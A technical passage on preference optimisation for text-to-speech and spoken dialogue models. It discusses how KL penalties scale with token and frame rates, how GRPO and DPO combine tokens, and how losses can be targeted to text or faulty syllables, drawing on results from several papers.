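Cutting $\beta$ tenfold ruined the DPO and WPO models but hardly affected the APO-zero and NCA models. If a lower token rate acts like a lower $\beta$, as argued earlier, APO-zero and NCA should need less retuning than DPO when moved between tokenisers, even without dividing the loss by length. Nobody has yet confirmed this by changing the tokeniser.

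The advantage depends on where the winners come from. When they came from a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice's error rate on LibriTTS was 3.27% with DPO, 3.22% with WPO, 3.32% with APO-zero and 3.62% with NCA, all lower than before training. For GPT-SoVITS, with real recordings as winners, none of the four methods improved on the 9.50% error rate before training. NCA came closest at 9.71%, and DPO reached 18.12%. These are single results without confidence intervals, so the small differences mean little.

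Vu and colleagues also cite *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (Li and colleagues, 2026), in which real recordings could again be worse training examples than synthetic pairs. A recording can differ from the model's own speech in pace and pausing as well as quality, and a loss that sums or averages log-ratios cannot separate those differences.

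## How should a KL penalty be set when the output is counted in frames?

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model, so it also limits how far the speaking rate can drift. The strength of this limit depends on the coefficient $\beta$ and on whether the loss counts divergence per token, per second or per utterance. A $\beta$ of 0.1 can therefore constrain one system tightly and have almost no effect on another.

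### Converting between units

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL is the nat. Let $K$ be the KL of a whole utterance that lasts $d$ seconds and contains $W$ words, with $f$ frames per second and $k$ tokens per frame. Then

$$\text{per second} = \frac{K}{d}, \quad \text{per frame} = \frac{K}{f d}, \quad \text{per token} = \frac{K}{f k d}, \quad \text{per word} = \frac{K}{W}.$$

Suppose a model with one codebook at 25 Hz reads the same 25 words once in 10 seconds and once in 12 seconds, with an estimated KL of 0.01 nats per token both times. These are estimates because KL is an average over many samples, and each figure comes from a single reading.

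| Unit | 10-second reading | 12-second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Per frame | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Per second | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per word | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Per utterance | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With several codebooks, KL divergence per token differs from KL divergence per frame. The compact text-to-speech model in *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 codebooks at 12.5 Hz, or 200 tokens per second. At that rate, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token equals 0.16 nats per frame, 2 nats per second and 20 nats for a ten-second utterance.

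### Summing or averaging

With $\beta = 0.1$, a summed penalty subtracts 0.25 from the reward for the faster reading and 0.30 for the slower one. The extra 0.05 would cancel a five-point advantage in recognition accuracy, if the reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. A penalty averaged over tokens subtracts 0.001 for each reading, so it doesn't favour either duration.

Silence dilutes an averaged KL penalty, as it does an averaged DPO margin. If the extra two seconds are predictable silence, the total KL stays at 2.5 nats, but the per-frame average falls from 0.01 to 0.0083 nats, so the penalty falls by a sixth. *Voxtral TTS* addresses a related problem in pretraining by giving frames without speech a lower loss weight and extremely long silences a weight of zero.

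These charges affect the choice between a fast and a slow reading only if the penalty is part of the reward. GRPO puts it in the loss instead. The gradient of the utterance's KL shows why this matters. With $D_t$ for the KL between the two models' predictions at position $t$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta K = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t + \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_{s>t} D_s\right].$$

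The $\nabla_\theta D_t$ terms pull each prediction back towards the reference model. The remaining terms make a token less likely if a lot of KL follows it, and only these discourage the model from continuing to speak. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular implementation that omits them by summing only the token-level gradients. GRPO's penalty omits them too. Penalties of this kind can still restrain duration, but only by keeping the probabilities of pauses, long vowels and the end token close to their original values.

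GRPO systems usually estimate $D_t$ from the sampled token. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) writes the common formula, known as k3:

$$\hat{D}_t = u_t - \log u_t - 1, \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The k3 estimate is never negative, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that it equals the true token-level KL on average when the samples come from the current policy. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that placing k3 in the loss gives a biased gradient for the sequence KL. Differentiating the formula shows that the average gradient at each token is that of KL(reference‖policy) instead of the intended KL(policy‖reference). These two divergences have nearly the same gradient while the models are close, so the bias should matter mainly after the policy has drifted far from the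 reference.

### Merging tokens in pairs

A thought experiment can separate the number of tokens from other differences between tokenisers. Suppose each pair of 25 Hz tokens becomes one 12.5 Hz token, with no information lost. This would be impractical, since CosyVoice 2's 6,561 token values would become about 43 million, but the merged tokens would describe exactly the same speech.

By the chain rule for KL, the divergence of a pair is the divergence of its first token plus the average divergence of its second token given the first:

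$$D(y_1, y_2) = D(y_1) + \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D(y_2 \mid y_1)\big].$$

The total for the utterance therefore stays the same. The ten-second reading had 250 tokens at 0.01 nats each and now has 125 at 0.02, which is 2.5 nats either way.

$\beta$ can stay the same if the penalty is summed over frames, but an averaged penalty doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, so its $\beta$ must be halved to 0.05 to subtract the same amount from a per-utterance reward.

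That halving rule doesn't apply to the usual GRPO loss, because GRPO divides both the policy term and the penalty by the token count. When the count halves, both gradients double, so their balance doesn't change. Apart from small differences in clipping and in the KL estimate, $\beta$ can stay the same. An optimiser such as Adam will also remove most of the change in overall gradient scale.

| What the penalty competes with | How the loss counts KL | $\beta$ after merging pairs |
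|---|---|---|
| One reward per utterance | Sum | Same |
| One reward per utterance | Average | Half |
| Policy term averaged over tokens | Average | Same |
| Policy term summed over tokens | Sum | Same |
| Policy term summed over tokens | Average | Half |
| Policy term averaged over tokens | Sum | Double |

### Divergence that nobody can hear

Developers of a real 12.5 Hz tokeniser train a new encoder and new codebooks instead of relabelling the output of a 25 Hz tokeniser. The new tokeniser keeps and discards different details of the sound, so a reference model trained on its tokens will be uncertain about different things, and the same audible change may add more or fewer nats to the KL. The merging result is therefore a baseline for comparison and can't predict the right $\beta$ for a new codec.

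Token-level KL can also rise without any change in the sound. If $z$ is the audio that a frozen decoder makes from the tokens $y$, the chain rule gives

$$D(y) = D(z) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(y \mid z)\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the KL of the audio is at most the KL of the tokens. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. In the merging example the last term was zero because one can recover the original tokens exactly.

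Suppose two tokens decode to the same sound. The reference model picks each half the time, and training shifts the policy to picking one of them 90% of the time. Each such choice adds 0.37 nats to the KL divergence. If one token in ten involves a choice like this, these choices add 9.2 nats over a ten-second utterance at 25 tokens per second, nearly four times the total in the earlier example, without changing how it sounds.

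Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can add another kind of spurious KL. Two copies of a model with identical weights give different probabilities if different parts are off. NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, the documentation for a text-to-speech model, tells users to disable dropout because it makes the KL loss unstable.

The inequality also limits duration drift, since duration is a function of the tokens. If the spoken duration of a given sentence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds both before and after training, shifting the mean by $\Delta$ seconds requires at least $2\Delta^2$ nats per utterance. Slowing by one second therefore takes at least 2 nats, and a total of 2.5 nats allows a shift of at most 1.1 seconds.

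To guarantee a duration shift of less than a quarter of a second, the KL divergence over the whole utterance would have to stay under about 0.125 nats, which leaves very little room for correcting pronunciation or anything else. A penalty on all tokens is therefore a blunt way to control duration. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) uses both a KL penalty against a frozen reference model and a separate reward for duration.

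### How GRPO combines the tokens of a group

Published speech objectives differ in their divisor. Gao and colleagues average both the policy term and the KL over each response, as in the original GRPO. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, a paper on spoken dialogue models, write a plain sum over tokens and a KL between the distributions of whole responses. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, use DAPO, a GRPO variant that divides by the number of tokens in the entire group, with the KL inside the same sum. Their models take speech as input but answer in text.

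The difference is clearest when one output never stops. Suppose seven readings have 250 tokens each and an eighth loops until it reaches 1,500.

| Rule | Weight of a looping token, relative to the others | Looping output's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average over each response | One sixth | 12.5% |
| Divide by all tokens in the group | Equal | 46% |
| Sum, with no division by length | Equal | 46% |

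Dividing by all tokens in the group also lowers the weight of the good readings. Eight normal readings would total 2,000 tokens, but the loop raises the total to 3,250, so each token in the seven good readings loses 38% of its weight.

The weaker penalty on looping tokens is part of a bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified in text models. Per-response averaging gives each token in a longer response a smaller update, so training penalises long bad answers less per token and favours shorter answers among good ones. Common implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, have the same bias. In speech, the effect would be small for two equally bad readings of 250 and 300 tokens, where the push against each token would be a sixth weaker in the slower reading.

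The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by response length, the division of advantages by their standard deviation, and the KL penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters in practice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small text model trained with per-response averaging tended to give longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO, because good and bad samples contribute about equally to each step, but more serious in GSPO, a related method that clips whole sequences instead of tokens.

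Readings of the same sentence usually differ much less in length than attempts at a maths problem do, so in text-to-speech the bias probably matters most for runaway outputs. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* avoids much of the issue by excluding repetitive outputs and outputs without a stop token from the GRPO update.

A rule that gives every token equal weight can still depend on duration. In M5-TTS, Li and colleagues give each frame an advantage based on recognition errors in the character being spoken. If a frame falls entirely within one character, all 16 of its tokens get that character's full advantage, however many frames the character lasts. In a summed loss, a character held twice as long would contribute its advantage twice as many times.

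### Training with and without the penalty

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, measured what happens to length without a KL penalty. They trained a Japanese model with GRPO and two recognition rewards. One compared an ordinary transcript of the speech with the text. The other used a transcript in kana, the Japanese phonetic script, which exposes mispronunciations that an ordinary transcript can hide.

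With $\beta = 0$, the kana reward more than doubled the average number of tokens within the first few thousand steps, while the ordinary reward changed it only moderately. With $\beta = 0.04$, most of this lengthening disappeared. On the test sentences, the average duration of speech from the selected kana-reward model was 98.5% of the original model's, compared with 97.1% for the selected ordinary-reward model.

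Per-response averaging can't explain the lengthening, because Zhu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO's way of combining tokens. The policy loss and settings were the same for both rewards, so the reward strongly affected how far length drifted. The token counts don't show whether the model spoke more slowly, repeated itself or added silence. Zhu and colleagues tested only two values of $\beta$, so their results don't show how small a penalty would have been enough.

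Elmakies and colleagues also needed a KL penalty. Their training diverged at $\beta = 0$, especially on larger datasets, and was stable at 0.02. Higher values reduced the reward.

By contrast, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) left out the KL term in *Align2Speak* because they found that training was faster and more stable without it. In one English comparison, their GRPO training cut the character error rate from 2.68% to 0.56%. They don't report durations, so it's unclear whether the speech also slowed down.

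They also used a lower learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is a fifteenth of the one Zhu and colleagues used, and trained for at most 2,000 iterations. They evaluated the model every 50 iterations and kept the checkpoint with the best recognition reward on validation data. A low learning rate and early stopping limit how far the policy moves even without a KL penalty, which may explain why they didn't need one.

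### Reported coefficients

The values of $\beta$ in this table are not directly comparable, especially between DPO and GRPO. The token rates for Gao and colleagues come from the tokeniser of CosyVoice 2, the model they trained.

| Source | Method | $\beta$ | Rate | How the loss combines tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 | 400 tokens per second | Sum |
| *Voxtral TTS*, semantic | DPO | 0.1 | 12.5 tokens per second | Sum |
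| *Voxtral TTS*, acoustic | DPO adapted to flow matching | 0.5 | 12.5 frames per second | Sum of squared errors |
| NVIDIA, Magpie-TTS | DPO | 0.01 | Not given | Not given |
| NVIDIA, Magpie-TTS | GRPO | 0 (default) | Not given | GRPO or Dr. GRPO |
| Hussain and colleagues | GRPO | No penalty | 21.5 frames per second | Sum |
| Gao and colleagues | GRPO | 0.1 | 25 tokens per second | Average over each response |
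| Zhu and colleagues | GRPO | 0.04 | Not given | Dr. GRPO |
| Li and colleagues, M5-TTS | GRPO | 0.01 | 200 tokens per second | Clips each codebook token separately |
| Elmakies and colleagues | GRPO | 0.02 | Text tokens | Divide by all tokens in the group |

Magpie-TTS probably runs at 21.5 frames per second. NVIDIA's example command stops generation after 430 steps, which at that rate is exactly 20 seconds.

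For DPO pairs of equal length, the product of $\beta$ and the token rate is more informative than $\beta$ alone. It is 4 per second for Tian and colleagues and 1.25 for Voxtral's semantic tokens. Their coefficients differ by a factor of 10 and their token rates by a factor of 32, but the products only by a factor of about 3. This is consistent with developers at high token rates ending up with smaller coefficients, though two systems are too few to establish a pattern. Voxtral's acoustic coefficient isn't comparable because it multiplies squared prediction errors instead of log-ratios.

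When GRPO divides the policy term and the KL by the same number, $\beta$ sets how much an output's log-ratio changes with its advantage. At the optimum of the KL-constrained objective, each extra unit of advantage raises the log-ratio, summed over the whole utterance, by $1/\beta$ nats, which is 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 25 at $\beta = 0.04$. Training doesn't settle at this optimum, because GRPO recomputes the advantages for every new group.

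Tian and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and 0.01 gave the best results. They found DPO sensitive to the number of updates, so they used a constant learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and batches large enough that one pass through the data took only 350 updates.

They then repeated the search with length-normalised DPO. All three values of $\beta$ improved on the untrained model and the choice between them mattered less, but none did as well as ordinary DPO at 0.01. They also report that ordinary DPO lengthened the speech relative to real recordings and that normalisation reduced the effect. Both claims are directly about speech tokens, but a draft of the paper has "x%" in place of both figures.

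The comparison is probably better evidence about $\beta$ than about normalisation. A ten-second utterance has 4,000 tokens in their set-up, so for two utterances of that length, a normalised $\beta$ of 1 gives the same margin as an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.00025. That is one-fortieth of the lowest value they tried without normalisation. The margins would have stayed near zero, so every pair would have kept a gradient weight of about 0.5. In that range $\beta$ only rescales the gradient, and AdamW, their optimiser in pretraining, largely cancels such rescaling. This would explain why the choice of $\beta$ made so little difference.

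### Setting a budget per second

Instead of fixing $\beta$, developers could choose a target for the divergence and let $\beta$ adjust during training. None of the speech systems in the table reports a budget per frame or per second, so there is no evidence here that one would keep the speaking rate steadier. It would be simple to implement:

1. Estimate the KL at every token of every sampled output, using log-probabilities from the policy and the reference model.
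2. Add up the tokens in each frame and the frames in each output.
3. Divide the batch's total KL by its total duration in seconds.
4. Raise $\beta$ if the result is above the target and lower it if the result is below, with a cap on the size of each change.

For example, if the target is 0.25 nats per second and a batch has 30 nats of KL over 80 seconds of speech, the measured rate is 0.375 nats per second, which is 50% above the target. With changes to $\beta$ capped at 20% per update, $\beta$ would rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

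The k3 formula has to be applied to each token before the results are added up. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied it to whole sequences of text, and the model failed to learn because the formula contains an exponential. A squared estimate, known as k2, worked. In speech, a reading might have 4,000 tokens, each with a log-ratio of −0.01. Applying k3 to each token gives a total of 0.2, while applying it once to the total log-ratio of −40 gives about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

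A KL target per frame needs a new value whenever the frame rate changes. A target of 0.25 nats per second is 0.005 per frame at 50 Hz, 0.01 at 25 Hz and 0.02 at 12.5 Hz. The target per second would stay the same if tokenisers differed only by lossless merging, so it is the better starting point for a new codec. Dividing a coefficient on the mean KL per token by the token rate gives the equivalent coefficient on the KL per second, so at 25 tokens per second 0.1 becomes 0.004.

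Silence dilutes a per-second KL budget just as it dilutes an average over tokens. Leaving silent frames out of the calculation would prevent this, but then nothing would keep pauses at their original length. Tracking speech and silence separately, each with its own target, would solve both problems.

A budget per word has an advantage in text-to-speech because the text fixes the number of words. In the first table, the 12-second reading uses 0.12 nats per word and the 10-second reading uses 0.10, so slower speech uses more of the budget. A pause also uses more if the policy departs from the reference model during it. The penalty would still have to be part of the reward to discourage slow speech directly. In open dialogue, the model could dilute a budget per word by giving a longer answer.

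## Which tokens should carry the preference signal?

A listener may reject a spoken reply because of one wrong word, but DPO and GRPO normally apply that judgement to every token in the reply. Suppose Moshi gets a date wrong in a ten-second, 25-word answer. The answer contains 1,000 audio tokens and 125 text tokens, including padding. Perhaps three of the text tokens carry the wrong date, yet GRPO gives all 1,125 tokens the same negative advantage.

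Most of these misdirected updates do little harm in the long run. A token that has no effect on the reward appears in both good and bad outputs, so its updates cancel out over many samples. In a single batch they cancel only partly, and the remainder acts as noise. If the updates are unrelated and similar in size, the noise grows with the square root of the token count, so 1,000 irrelevant tokens add about 32 times as much noise as one.

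Developers can reduce the noise by masking the loss, which means counting only a chosen set of tokens. If $\ell_t(y)$ is the log-ratio of token $t$ and $S(y)$ is the chosen set, the DPO margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t \in S(y_w)} \ell_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \in S(y_l)} \ell_t(y_l)\right].$$

A mask also changes how duration affects the loss. The table shows the token counts for the same 25 words spoken in 10 and in 12 seconds.

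| Tokens in the loss | 10 seconds | 12 seconds | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without padding | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Moshi's text stream, with padding | 125 | 150 | 25 |
| Moshi's text and audio streams | 1,125 | 1,350 | 225 |

If the loss covers only unpadded text tokens, two responses with the same words have the same number of tokens. Moshi pads its text stream to one token per frame, so the number of tokens in a text-only loss still grows with duration, but at one ninth the rate of a loss over both text and audio.

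### Leaving out the audio stream

Wu and colleagues first tried to train Moshi on the probabilities of both streams. They report that training was unstable and the results were poor, but give no figures for these runs. They then compared several losses on the finished dataset, using length-normalised DPO for the preference terms. The scores are averages over the same benchmarks as the earlier comparison of losses.

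| Loss | Questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| Text only | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| Text and audio in one margin | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Separate margins for text and audio | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| Preference loss on text, cross-entropy on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Adding audio tokens to the preference loss removed the gains and left the model slightly worse than before training. Wu and colleagues suggest that their preferred replies didn't necessarily sound better than the rejected ones, since the pairs differed in content and timing. If so, the audio tokens would have carried no consistent preference signal.

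That can't be the whole explanation, because the version in the last row used no preference loss on audio. It used cross-entropy there instead, the ordinary supervised loss, which only trains the model to reproduce given tokens. This version kept the safety gain but had the lowest question-answering score. Training on these audio tokens seems to have hurt question answering whether or not the loss compared a winner with a loser.

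Ideally, a loss on text tokens alone would use the probability of the words summed over every way of speaking them, but that sum is far too large to compute. Wu and colleagues instead use the probability of the text tokens given the audio that accompanied them, so the audio still affects the loss as context. They think this may be why the same data worked less well for a second Moshi voice, whose replay length rose sharply. In their early experiments, a very different voice could make training diverge.

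### Text and speech gradients

Chen and colleagues measured how much each type of token contributes to an update. For a given training example, they computed the gradient twice, once from a loss on the text tokens ($g_T$) and once from a loss on the speech tokens ($g_S$). They then recorded

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert g_T \rVert}{\lVert g_S \rVert}, \qquad \cos = \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\lVert g_T \rVert\, \lVert g_S \rVert}.$$

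The ratio compares the sizes of the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues computed both for every layer and for the whole model, under supervised training, DPO and GRPO.

Chen and colleagues found that text dominates the gradient under the preference losses, and that the cosine is close to zero on average but varies widely. The speech tokens contribute a weak, erratic signal. They plot the distribution of the ratio but don't state its value.

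The more numerous tokens do not necessarily control the update, because the size of a summed gradient also depends on how closely its terms align. For example, 33 text tokens that each contribute one unit in the same direction add up to 33, while 1,000 speech tokens that each contribute one unit in unrelated directions add up to about 32. The two gradients are nearly equal in size, although there are about 30 times as many speech tokens.

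The ratio is harder to interpret because the description of the measurement doesn't specify whether each loss is a sum or an average over its tokens. Averaging would divide the speech gradient by a much larger number than the text gradient. With 33 text tokens and 1,000 speech tokens, a gradient ratio of 10 with averaged losses corresponds to 0.33 with summed losses. The finding that text dominates could therefore depend partly on this choice, while the cosine would be the same either way.

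The reward is also less reliable for sound than for words. Chen and colleagues took 40 prompts, sampled about eight replies to each from two spoken dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and had people and automatic judges rate them. One judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also supplied the training rewards. Its rankings of replies to the same prompt correlated with human rankings as follows.

| Model that produced the replies | Content | Sound |
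|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.58 | 0.29 |

GRPO and preference pairs rely on rankings within a prompt. All five automatic judges were worse at ranking sound than content. This may be partly because responses to the same prompt differed less in sound. For VITA-Audio, the variance of the human ratings within a prompt was 1.07 for content and 0.39 for sound.

### Preference updates on text, supervision on speech

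Chen and colleagues' remedy is to apply GRPO only to text tokens and to train on all tokens with a supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the cross-entropy on example replies, and its job is to hold the speech tokens near natural-sounding speech. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training. It starts from

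$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = 0.8 \times \sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big) \times \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4},$$

where $R$ is the set of scores, from 1 to 5, for the replies to one prompt, and $k$ sets how sharply the middle factor rises. GRPO gets more weight when at least one reply is acceptable and the scores are well spread. A running average then smooths $\lambda$ from step to step.

The table shows results for VITA-Audio. Reasoning is the average of four VoiceBench tests, which for the first four rows was calculated from the main results. Expressiveness is the average score on VStyle, which runs from 1 to 5.

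| Training | Tokens with a preference loss | Reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.9 | 2.55 |
| Supervised only | None | 50.0 | 2.59 |
| GRPO only | All | 52.0 | 2.43 |
| GRPO only | Text | 53.1 | 2.56 |
| Equal mix | All | 48.7 | 2.48 |
| Equal mix | Text | 52.6 | 2.60 |
| Adaptive mix | All | 48.8 | 2.50 |
| Adaptive mix | Text | 55.2 | 2.92 |

The text-only version did better in all three comparisons. Its advantage was small with GRPO alone (1.1 points for reasoning and 0.13 for expressiveness) and grew to 6.4 points and 0.42 with the adaptive mix.

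The choice of tokens explains only part of the best result. Without the running average, the adaptive text-only version scored 53.2 for reasoning and 2.53 for expressiveness, about the same as text-only GRPO with no supervised loss. The schedule for $\lambda$ therefore mattered about as much as the mask. Each configuration has only one score, so it's hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

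The effect is much larger with DPO. On OpenAudioBench, a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, VITA-Audio scored 55.0 before training, 54.4 after text-only DPO and 35.1 after DPO on all tokens. Its expressiveness score was 2.56 after text-only DPO and 1.22 after DPO on all tokens, which is close to the lowest possible score.

The quality of the preference pairs is a more likely cause of this collapse than the number of speech tokens. At a fixed $\beta$, more tokens make the sigmoid saturate after a smaller change in each one, which should restrain the model. Chen and colleagues chose winners and losers by weighting content and sound scores equally, so an unreliable sound score could determine which reply won. DPO can also lower the likelihood of both replies, as it did in Vu and colleagues' experiments, and applying the loss to all tokens allows this to happen to the speech tokens too.

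However, training on speech tokens isn't always harmful. On Kimi-Audio, GRPO on all tokens raised expressiveness from 2.56 to 2.65, while DPO on all tokens lowered it to 1.70. The full adaptive method reached 2.90. There is no run with text-only GRPO alone on that model, so the mask's contribution is unknown.

Human raters found the adaptively trained VITA-Audio more natural than the original model in 66.2% of comparisons and less natural in 20.0%. This comparison tests the whole training recipe and does not isolate the effect of token choice. None of the measurements include speaking rate.

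### Finding the faulty syllable

A text-only loss can't be used in text-to-speech, because the text is the input and the model generates only speech tokens. The preference may still concern just a fraction of a second of speech. Kotoge and Sasaki (2025), in *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, studied a Japanese word that is read *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "hard". A model that produces the wrong reading may still pronounce every other word in the sentence correctly.

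Their method builds on KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output instead of a pair. Their token-level version, TKTO, first trains two auxiliary models. One, $\pi^+$, learns from the correct labels, and the other, $\pi^-$, learns from the same data with the labels swapped. Tokens on which the two disagree are probably the ones that matter. Let $r_t$ be a token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$, with extreme values cut off. The token's weight is

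$$w_t = e^{\mu r_t}.$$

The factor $\mu$ is positive for desirable outputs and negative for undesirable ones, so in a bad output the tokens that $\pi^-$ favours get the most weight. The loss for a desirable output is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t\,\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_t - z_t)\big),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the token's log-ratio, $z_t$ is a baseline estimated from the KL divergence, and $\lambda_D$ is a constant. For undesirable outputs the difference inside the sigmoid changes sign.

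For the ambiguous word, the average log-ratio between the auxiliary models was −1.54 in undesirable outputs and 0.22 in desirable ones, compared with 0.12 over all tokens. The paper's headline claim of a 12.8 times stronger reward for the targeted tokens matches the figure for undesirable outputs, since 1.54 divided by 0.12 is 12.8. In desirable outputs, the average for the targeted tokens was less than twice the average over all tokens.

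Even a strong weighting leaves most of the loss on other tokens. Suppose an undesirable sentence has 125 tokens, ten of which belong to the wrong word, and $\mu$ is −1. Each of the ten gets a weight of about 4.7. If the other weights stay near 1, the sentence's effective length, or the sum of its weights, is about 162 tokens. The wrong word's share of the weight rises from 8% to 29%, but this share is still smaller in longer sentences.

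The separate sigmoid for each token in TKTO also changes the effect of length. In DPO, a long utterance saturates the single sigmoid sooner, which shrinks the gradient for all its tokens. Because each token in TKTO saturates on its own, a 20-second recording keeps contributing about twice as much as a 10-second one. A value of $\beta$ taken from an utterance-level loss would be very weak in TKTO, since with $\beta = 0.1$ a sigmoid argument of 4 requires a change of 40 nats in a single token rather than over the whole utterance.

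Kotoge and Sasaki trained a Japanese version of CosyVoice 2 and repeated the experiment with an ambiguous Chinese character. The table gives the percentage of correct readings.

| Method | Data | Japanese, female voice | Japanese, male voice | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 68.3% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| DPO | Pairs | 70.6% | 69.3% | 68.2% |
| KTO | Pairs | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
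| TKTO | Pairs | 68.1% | 70.1% | 74.6% |
| KTO | Unpaired | 93.3% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| TKTO | Unpaired | 94.9% | 95.8% | 89.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using unpaired data. The model usually read a given sentence correctly every time or wrongly every time, so only 10.5% of the Japanese sentences yielded both a good and a bad sample. DPO could use 1,500 pairs, while the unpaired methods could use 9,000 samples.

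With the same data, TKTO beat KTO by 0.6 to 6.6 percentage points. The two methods differ in both the token weights and the placement of the sigmoid, so the gain may not all come from targeting the right tokens. Raters also scored TKTO slightly higher for naturalness, at 4.21 out of 5, against 4.17 for KTO and 4.09 for the base model.

Fine-grained preference optimisation (FPO) uses labels for the faulty parts of a sample to apply the training loss selectively to them. With a strict mask, the effective length is the length of the fault. A ten-token mispronunciation counts as ten tokens whether the sentence is short or long, which avoids the dilution caused by averaging. But a 30-second loop is faulty throughout, so it can still dominate a summed loss even with a mask.

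### From wrong characters to codec frames

*M5-TTS* derives its local signal from a speech recogniser. For each character of the text, Li and colleagues count the recognition errors in every output of a GRPO group and compare them at that position:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\mu_j - e_{i,j}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the number of errors at character $j$ in output $i$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the group's mean and standard deviation at that character. If one of eight outputs mispronounces a character, it gets a local advantage of −2.65 there and the other seven get +0.38. Where all eight have the same number of errors, the local advantage is zero.

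Earlier tokens may also cause an error, so the system spreads negative advantages backwards within a clause, shrinking them by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) with each character. It then uses timestamps to assign each character's advantage to the frames where that character is spoken.

For a ten-second Chinese sentence of 40 characters, an ordinary utterance-level reward would spread the −2.65 over all 125 frames. The local penalty adds up to at most the equivalent of 1.6 characters, or about 5 frames. Li and colleagues halve the local advantage before adding it to the utterance-level advantages.

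How much of the speech is blamed for a mistake depends on characters rather than frames, so the blame would cover the same characters at any frame rate. A drawn-out character still counts for more than a short one. The loss for the first codebook is divided by the number of generated decisions, so the same mistake counts for less in longer speech.

Skipped characters are hard for any local method to handle because they leave no frames to penalise. M5-TTS attaches the penalty to the next available boundary or to the end of the output. Some of the penalty therefore falls on the decision to stop, which comes too early in truncated speech.

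GRPO reduced M5-TTS's error rate from 1.70% to 1.37% on the standard Chinese test, from 3.60% to 2.91% in English, and from 20.92% to 17.48% on difficult Chinese sentences. Li and colleagues point out that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the local feedback, because training also used rewards for speaker similarity and pauses.

The pause reward is the share of gaps between characters that stay within set limits, with longer gaps allowed at punctuation. It can distinguish a pause at a comma from one in the middle of a phrase, which a penalty on total duration can't. But the reward is a single score for the whole utterance, so one badly placed pause still lowers the advantage of every frame.

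### Assigning each reward to its own tokens

Some outputs contain tokens that serve different purposes. In *DuraS2ST*, the translation model first writes a plan for its wording and length, then produces a response in which four acoustic tokens follow each text token. Deng and colleagues worried that penalising speech for having the wrong duration would also penalise a good plan. They therefore calculate a translation-quality advantage, which applies to all tokens, and a separate duration advantage, which applies only to the spoken response.

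If the duration advantage applies only to response tokens, then with a 150-token plan and a 300-token response it acts on 300 tokens instead of 450. A longer plan adds no tokens to the duration term, but it can still weaken that term if the loss is divided by the length of the whole output.

The restriction has a drawback for this system, which is meant to control duration through planning. If a translation runs long because the plan has too many words, the duration penalty still applies only to the spoken part. The model can respond by speaking faster, and the penalty never directly discourages the wordy plan. The main experiments remove the duration reward but don't compare this assignment rule with ordinary GRPO, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

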